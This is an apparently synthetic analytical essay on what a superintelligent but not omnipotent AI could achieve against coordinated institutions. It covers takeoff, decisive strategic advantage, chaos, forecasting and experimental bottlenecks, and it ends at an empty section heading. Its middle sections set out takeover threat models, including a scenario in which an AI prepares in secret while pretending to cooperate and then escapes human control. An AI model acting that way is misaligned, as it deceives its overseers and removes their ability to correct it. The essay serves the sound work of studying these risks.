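# What a superintelligent but not all-powerful AI could achieve against coordinated human institutions

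## What counts as superintelligence, as coordination and as defeat

A superintelligent AI, or ASI, is a hypothetical system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shaped much of the current debate over whether people could control one. Writers in this tradition have often treated such a system as able to do almost anything. Sotala (2018) made this simplification explicit in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, arguing that we can assume a superintelligence is nearly omnipotent but have to ask what each ability is good for when a system is weaker.

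The problem is harder if we don't assume the AI is all-powerful. A real superintelligence would have to obey physics, wait for experiments to finish, work from incomplete information and run on machines that people own. What it could achieve against governments, armies, companies and the public acting together depends a good deal on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent, how well we assume the humans coordinate, and what we count as defeat.

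### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched human experts in every domain without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI.

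The wording is based on a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide rather than a test. Intelligence is a continuum on this scale, so they care less about exact thresholds than about a wide gap between AGI and ASI.

They set a floor for how wide the margin must be. An ASI should reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Such a group would put in at least 100,000 person-years, and the ASI should need far less time than the group, perhaps a year or less.

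People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The definition prevents this by limiting humans to ten years with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system becomes an ASI once it does no better with help from a large group of humans than it does alone. They set this aside, partly because people who use AI to increase their own abilities could push the threshold very high.

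AI systems of late 2026 are not yet superintelligent, mainly because they lack breadth. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. The recent feats they list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Most of the feats they list are in mathematics and software, and they note that such work still has high computing costs. They do not think anyone can reliably forecast how long it will take to close the remaining gap.

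### Organisations and coordination

Groups of people already outperform individuals, and AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gathers some of the evidence. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. Groups benefit from having more people, from specialisation and from members teaching one another. They also correct errors. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, four-person groups solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, and on the problems no one solved, wrong suggestions were rejected mostly by members other than the proposer. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments involved small groups solving puzzles, so they are weak evidence about how a ministry or an army would perform.

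Organisations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that the American retailer Target was probably much smarter than any individual about setting up procedures that put someone in place to respond quickly, but that it may have taken months or years to work them out. Organisations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A commenter on the AI Impacts article pointed out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long known to be wrong. The commenter concluded that corporations are not superintelligences, because a superintelligence would make no error that a human observer could identify. A reply countered that this kind of efficiency is relative, because a company may look foolish compared with a market and still outclass any single person.

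DeepMind sets the bar for superintelligence above organisations because a hospital or a large firm would already qualify if outperforming one person were enough. A single ASI may also consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so Genewein and colleagues compare it, as a collective, with human collectives. They therefore don't have to define what counts as one machine.

Coordinated institutions are states, armed forces, companies and public bodies that share information and act jointly against a common opponent. The degree of coordination varies widely. At the low end, an attacked company tells its regulator, which warns other firms. At the high end, states that distrust one another pool their intelligence and follow a plan they agreed on beforehand. Two of the studies that AI Impacts cites suggest that the degree matters. Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that a group's success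 across varied tasks had more to do with its members' ability to coordinate than with their average or highest intelligence. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups with a history of working together were better at detecting deception than newly formed ones, while earlier research had found new groups no better at it than individuals. It is very uncertain whether that result carries over to governments, but if it does, an alliance that first meets during an emergency would start at a disadvantage against a deceptive opponent.

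### Intelligence, knowledge and power

An AI's ability to reason is separate from its knowledge and from its power to act. It might be smart enough to plan the perfect attack on a power grid but lack the grid's wiring diagrams, or have the diagrams but no access to the switches. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) bases a policy on this distinction. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent because of limits set by physics and the theory of computation, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the same words even to an optimal reasoner.

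Bostrom tried to bridge the gap between intelligence and power with a list of six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises them:

- intelligence amplification, with which an AI improves itself;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping control;
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure;
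- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else.

An AI that excelled only at AI research could use that skill to give itself others, such as social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, a system improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly once humans can no longer stop it.

An ability counts as a superpower on this list only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with all six would therefore defeat any human coalition almost by definition. The DeepMind floor is far lower, because it compares the AI with tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem with old tools and command no armies or factories. A system could meet that standard and still face opponents with vastly more people and machines, newer technology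 and physical possession of the sites it needs. Most of the uncertainty concerns systems that fall between these two standards.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that more intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that humans became dominant because of a small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* adds that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence, among them the ability to perform human cognitive tasks and a quantity that varies along a single dimension. We can't infer how much control over the world a system would gain from its task performance alone.

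Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare or social manipulation, even if it were mediocre at everything else. The skill it would need depends on the defences it faces. For example, it would have to be better at biological attack to pose a major risk in a world with strong biological defences.

### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

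Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years. Bostrom drew the lines elsewhere. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he gave a fast takeoff minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, so a takeoff that many people would now describe as slow would have been moderate in his book. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

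rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once the system reached human level, first because investors would notice it and later because the system would do the work itself. Crossover is his term for the point at which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

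Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, set out this argument step by step and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that rapid progress before crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring crossover close. She gave the example of Google making search 10% faster. If its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of their time. Its next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times faster, and feedback that small takes a very long time to have much effect.

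*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* points out that fast-takeoff scenarios also assume both that intelligence speeds progress up enormously and that the whole process is short in absolute terms. These assumptions are distinct, though people tend to conflate them. An AI that did a century of research in one year would achieve a hundredfold speed-up and still leave governments a year to react. Whether a year is enough depends on their response lag, the time between the start of a hostile action and an effective joint reaction. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists time for institutions to coordinate among the benefits of a slow takeoff. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects the world to face its hardest decisions on a timescale far too short for institutions as they now work.

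A decisive strategic advantage, another of Bostrom's terms, is a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals together. The online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, a lead that would be enough against divided opponents may not be enough if they unite. The holder could also be a state, which some strategists expect to gain the advantage by controlling an AI.

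An AI could also take over without any such lead. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more functions to AI systems because doing so is advantageous, until the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them for anyone to switch them off.

### A ladder of outcomes

"Defeat" can mean several things, and it helps to set them out in order of severity.

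| Outcome | What happens | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | Particular firms, places or groups suffer harm | Contain it by ordinary means |
| Wide disruption | Whole countries suffer, possibly with millions of deaths | Recover, at great cost |
| Takeover | An AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control | Perhaps survive, but not reverse it |
| Extinction | Every human dies | Nothing |

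*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a similar scale. A "deviation" causes harm too minor for national emergency planning, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers the most severe and permanent events, such as extinction. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" belongs with wide disruption. He defines it as enough power to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning at least ten million deaths.

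A more severe outcome is not necessarily harder for an AI to achieve. *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. An AI that killed most of humanity and then shut down when its power stations failed would have caused a catastrophe without taking control.

Arguments about one outcome are often used to support claims about another. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to fear wide disruption, but it does not show that an AI could rule afterwards. The step from takeover to extinction is just as uncertain. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a self-described speculative and low-effort piece, argues that a takeover would probably kill a large fraction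 of people but is unlikely to cause literal extinction. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used sets of comparable events to estimate how far AI might come to control the world. He found that the expected degree of control far exceeded the probability of extinction, though he also calls the exercise rough. Even so, it would be a serious mistake to take a low estimate for extinction as reassurance about takeover.

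### The main positions

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep the AI under control. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or become permanently powerless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without enabling anyone to prevail over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" comparable in its effects to the internet, are close to this last camp.

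The first two camps largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be but disagree about who would control it. The replacement camp disagrees with both about how powerful it would be, so the strength of coordinated institutions bears most directly on that disagreement.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined such disputes by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and much less over values. One pair they compared was the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that countermeasures will keep up because personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages, as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to hold a lasting lead. Yampolskiy argues that nobody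 can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself, since this would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

Both could be right, because institutions might fend off one attack after another without ever obtaining a guarantee. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men do contradict each other on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Whether people can recover also separates wide disruption from takeover.

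## What no intelligence can compute or predict

Some limits apply to every mind, however capable. If one of them kept a superintelligence from planning well, people would have some protection without doing anything. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit: fundamental physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. A few are so far beyond human abilities that they would not matter in a conflict with people, while others already hinder ordinary plans.

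### Near and distant limits

The physical limits on computing are the furthest from being reached. No signal travels faster than light, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a region of space can hold. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt device could in principle erase more than 10²⁰ bits every second. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, less than most people take to react to a flash. An AI fighting human institutions would run short of chips or electricity long before it came near these limits.

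The limits of logic also have little bearing on such a conflict. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. These results concern all cases at once, whereas an attacker only has to understand the software that runs a particular power station. They may matter more to defenders, because they also rule out a general method for proving whether any given AI program will behave safely.

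The need to run experiments and build things constrains an AI much sooner. It has to wait for the results of experiments on any system that it can't simulate precisely enough, and Genewein and colleagues mention organisms, economies and societies as examples. Building things also takes time and energy, so an AI that needed a new weapon or factory would have to wait for it, and its opponents could use the delay.

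Ignorance matters at least as much. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them as observations come in. No prediction method makes fewer mistakes than AIXI's when averaged over all computable environments. Yet even AIXI starts out uncertain and has to explore. It is also impossible to compute, so a real ASI could only approximate it. Governments and armies can increase an opponent's ignorance by keeping secrets, whereas they can't change physical limits such as the speed of light.

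Genewein and colleagues caution that knowing these limits rarely tells us whether an ASI could achieve a specific feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The same is true of feats in a conflict. A claim that a particular attack is impossible needs an argument about that attack, and chaos theory provides one for attacks that depend on long-range prediction.

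### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that such knowledge would have to be perfect. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even an almost perfect measurement soon becomes useless for prediction.

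A short derivation shows how soon. Let δ be the error in the first measurement. After a time t, the error has grown to roughly

error(t) = δ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches Δ:

δ e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ and taking the natural logarithm gives

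T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon. It depends on the logarithm of δ, so each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the horizon by the same amount, about 6.9/λ. A more intelligent forecaster may build better instruments or a better model, but λ stays the same because it is a property of the system.

Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts using a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and the ball bounces among them at constant speed. Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b. It then strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes this angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles the error in direction, and by the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disk, the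 true path and the predicted one lie at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never greater than 1,

new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it reaches at least 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk entirely.

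λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. A player who could place the ball to within a thousand atoms' width would lose track of it in just under eight bounces. Improving that precision a thousandfold, to a single atom's width, would add only about four bounces. Further precision would help little, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

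Weather is the best-known chaotic system that people care about. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about 10 days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasts become random at about 15 days. If both figures are right, better models and instruments might extend useful forecasts by a few days but not by a month. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly linear pace, which Heninger and Johnson guess is the result of applying exponentially growing computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

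Some forecasts are still possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than people at finding these statistical patterns. In messier systems, though, the statistics themselves may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

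Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies microscopic noise into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle. If so, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person.

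### Acting without a forecast

An agent can often succeed without predicting far ahead. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so they mostly stay out of the chaotic part of the board. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly noted that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Another commenter suggested that a capable AI, asked for a plan, would choose one that doesn't depend on unpredictable events.

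An agent can also make a system more predictable. Rapid vibration will hold an upside-down pendulum upright, and warehouse owners mark their floors so that robots can always determine their location. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern cites the warehouse example as a case of changing the problem, and quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

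Chaos can even help an agent control a system, because small pushes have large effects. With precise enough measurements, the agent could steer the system with very little force. Commenters disagreed about how far this goes. One pointed out that the agent would have to keep intervening, because the system stops following the plan once the agent loses contact with it. Commenters also raised the possibility that opponents could react faster and cancel out each push, or base their decisions on random numbers that the AI can't observe or influence.

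Institutions could use this last point by cutting an AI's sensors and communications, and a navy could choose its patrol routes at random. Neither measure requires them to be as clever as the AI. But chaos alone is no reason to expect an AI to plan worse than people, who have to plan in the same chaotic world. As another commenter noted, a superintelligence could be far from omniscient and still be far above humans.

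### Hard computations

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The work needed to sort a list grows only slowly as the list gets longer. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, every known method of guaranteeing the best answer can take exponentially longer as cities are added. Many planning and design problems are similarly hard, so some writers conclude that extra intelligence would bring little extra power.

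Gwern breaks the argument that computational complexity limits AI into steps: most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals; solving those cases brings only slightly larger rewards; and those rewards make little difference in the long run. He thinks every step is doubtful or false.

Complexity theory mostly concerns exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Logistics companies face the same problem and routinely plan deliveries with good approximations. Complexity classes also don't account for differences in hardware and programming, so two agents can face the same theoretical limit while one is thousands of times faster.

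Small advantages can also add up. Based on their ratings, the chess program Komodo had an expected score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern calculates that its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, if their imperfect shortcuts were better than the ones evolution gave us.

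The technology writer Ramez Naam applied computational complexity to AI development. He suggested that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that this makes no sense as stated, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort, and the copy would be just as intelligent. Diminishing returns remain possible, but we can't determine how steep they would be from a complexity class.

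Encryption is the clearest case in which people rely on hard computations for protection. It works because, as far as anyone knows, attackers can't solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. But Gwern considers the mathematics one of the least important factors in a system's security. The American National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to implant bugs, tapped private cables and obtained keys by legal order, none of which requires solving those problems.

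Some of the assumed limits are unproven. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI results, what they describe as candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. A valid refutation would not by itself make hard problems easy in practice, but it would be a reason not to base a defence on a conjecture just because most experts believe it.

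A commenter on the forum version of Gwern's *Complexity no bar to AI* objected that complexity is a decent guide to what is hard, especially when it measures the difficulty of finding an approximate answer to a typical case. That seems right, so some specific feats, such as exact simulation of large quantum systems on ordinary computers, may stay out of reach. But these limits give institutions no general protection, because an AI can usually look for an easier way to reach the same goal.

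### Forecasting human affairs

Politics and war have no known Lyapunov exponent, so we have to estimate the limit of prediction from the track records of human and machine forecasters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that geopolitical events involve a lot of chance that no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly trained teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

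The early evidence favoured them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best AI systems over four quarters. Both teams answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports the results as head-to-head scores, which are negative when the AI team did worse.

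| Quarter | AI team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros led every time, although in the last quarter of 2024 their lead was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put them ahead of individual AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* also cast doubt on earlier claims that AI had caught up, because most of them came from tests on events that had already happened, where information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results.

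ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation, and that the results fitted parity better than superiority.

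Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about teams. It also raised the problem of models copying market prices. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market prices for questions, the model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

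To address the copying problem, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters with the market prices they had seen. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten those prices once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The prices may already be near the limit of what anyone can know, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the benchmark may be poor at detecting a forecaster who is better than the market.

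On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that the work took him less than 150 hours and cost a couple of thousand dollars. In the summer 2025 Cup, an AI entrant that Metaculus tracked placed 37th of 551.

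The Cup is still a limited test, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and its questions reach only about four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such wins to exhibition results. But its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, has changed his mind since 2025 and now thinks that AI is close to human performance, mainly because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

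*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because none of these results compares a 2026 system with a current team of top forecasters who have their own tools, and matching humans is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim looks much weaker than it did in 2025. The systems that matched human forecasters are far from superintelligent, so the claim now holds only if there is very little left to gain above the human level. A new round of superforecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute planned for autumn 2026, should be a better test.

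Older evidence suggests that skilled people can predict events much further ahead than others can. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This fivefold difference suggests that most officials and officers are limited by their own skill rather than by the nature of events, though it doesn't show how much further ahead a machine could predict.

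An AI that forecast no better than the best people would still be faster and cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI could ask thousands of questions about its opponents every day. But its opponents could buy similar help. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government.

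An AI in conflict with governments would also have to answer harder questions than those in the tournaments. It would need conditional forecasts of how a government would respond if the AI took a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

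## Why new knowledge and technology take time

The limits on prediction apply to technology as well as politics. An AI that designed a new weapon or material would be predicting how matter behaves, and it would usually have to build the thing to find out whether it was right. The experimental bottleneck is the time these physical tests take, which better reasoning cannot remove. The delay this gives institutions depends on how long each test takes and how many tests the AI needs after working out what it can without them.

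### Why designs need testing

Quantum mechanics determines how any molecule or material behaves, but its equations are too hard to solve exactly, so chemists use approximations. Even then, a good simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. A designer who relies on an approximation can't be sure which of its errors matter until someone makes the material.

Medicine shows how slow testing can be. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, by Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, puts the number of potentially interesting drug-like molecules at around 10³³. Making a candidate takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. These times are near the slow end, because an alloy needs no trials in patients and a weapon maker could skip most safety tests, though it would still need to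 know that the weapon worked.

Discoveries also build on earlier ones. Luuk asks why Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein, did not produce a theory of relativity. He lacked algebraic notation and calculus. He also lacked detailed records of the planets and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment on light, which more intelligence alone could not have given him.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little or no evidence. Luuk replies that such inferences become knowledge only once an experiment confirms them. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. The example also supports Bostrom, because the prediction was correct all along, and anyone willing to gamble on it could have done so decades earlier. An AI could likewise gamble on an untested design, but its odds would get worse with every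 untested step. If a design had ten such steps, each with a 90% chance of working the first time, the whole design would have only about a 35% chance of doing so.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low, and Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applied the same reasoning to AI. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He listed five factors that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

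- the speed of the outside world, because cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another;
- the need for data, which particle physicists lack even though they have plenty of ingenious theories;
- intrinsic complexity, which makes chaotic systems hard to predict;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits;
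- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Human constraints would affect a hostile AI differently from the law-abiding system Amodei had in mind. A hostile AI might save time by running dangerous experiments without waiting for approval, but it would need a laboratory whose owners were willing to help or didn't realise what they were doing.

Most of these factors weaken over time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less as it finds ways around them, except for physical laws, which it cannot change.

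He expects large gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long series of experiments. Another is that discoveries often come late. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. He also thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

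Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. Still, a tenfold gain would be modest for the system he describes, with millions of copies that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Critics of the essay objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the best humans. A more capable system would probably find ways around the limiting factors sooner, but it would face the same ones at first.

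### A model of the bottleneck

Luuk turned the argument into a simple model. A researcher faces a pool of untested hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would prove productive. With probability β, the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

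In this model β represents intelligence. It is 0 for someone who always guesses and 1 for someone who always chooses perfectly. A test takes the same time whoever chooses it, and a researcher needs 1/π(β) tests on average to reach the next success. The speed-up that a better chooser has over a worse one is then

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Suppose the AI has a β of 0.9, a human researcher has a β of 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive:

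π(0.9) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

π(0.1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

M = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

The AI makes progress about 4.8 times as fast as the human. Its advantage is greater when good ideas are rarer, because the human then wastes more tests.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Speed-up for β of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 9.0 |

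The speed-up can never exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is 9 here. This ceiling depends on the value given to the human. With a human β of 0.009 it would be 100, and with 0.0009 it would be 1,000. Luuk chose these values to compare different gaps in intelligence and did not measure them in working scientists, so we can't use the formula to estimate how much faster than people a real superintelligence would be.

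He also ran simulations in which researchers could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. In the two settings compared below, they started with a tenth of the relevant knowledge and faced nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 units in the physical one. The table gives the average time over 100 runs to make every available gain.

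| Researcher | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect chooser needed 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, mostly because Luuk assumed that each physical test would use 100 times as many units. It is more useful to know that even the perfect chooser needed about nine tests. If a physical test took a month, the perfect chooser would need about nine months and the regular researcher more than seven years. If it took a day, the perfect chooser would need about nine days and the regular researcher about three months. Institutions facing the perfect chooser would therefore have most of a year to react in the first case and little more than a week in the second.

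The AI's speed-up over a regular researcher can grow even when the AI itself becomes slower. When researchers started with 70% of the knowledge and faced no added useless hypotheses, the regular researcher took 22.0 units of time and the superintelligent one took 12.2. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised these times to 97.8 and 13.1, which increased the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5. Luuk uses such results to argue that a fast takeover through new physical technology would require a chain of conditions to hold. He also finds that compulsory approvals reduce the AI's lead.

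### What the model leaves out

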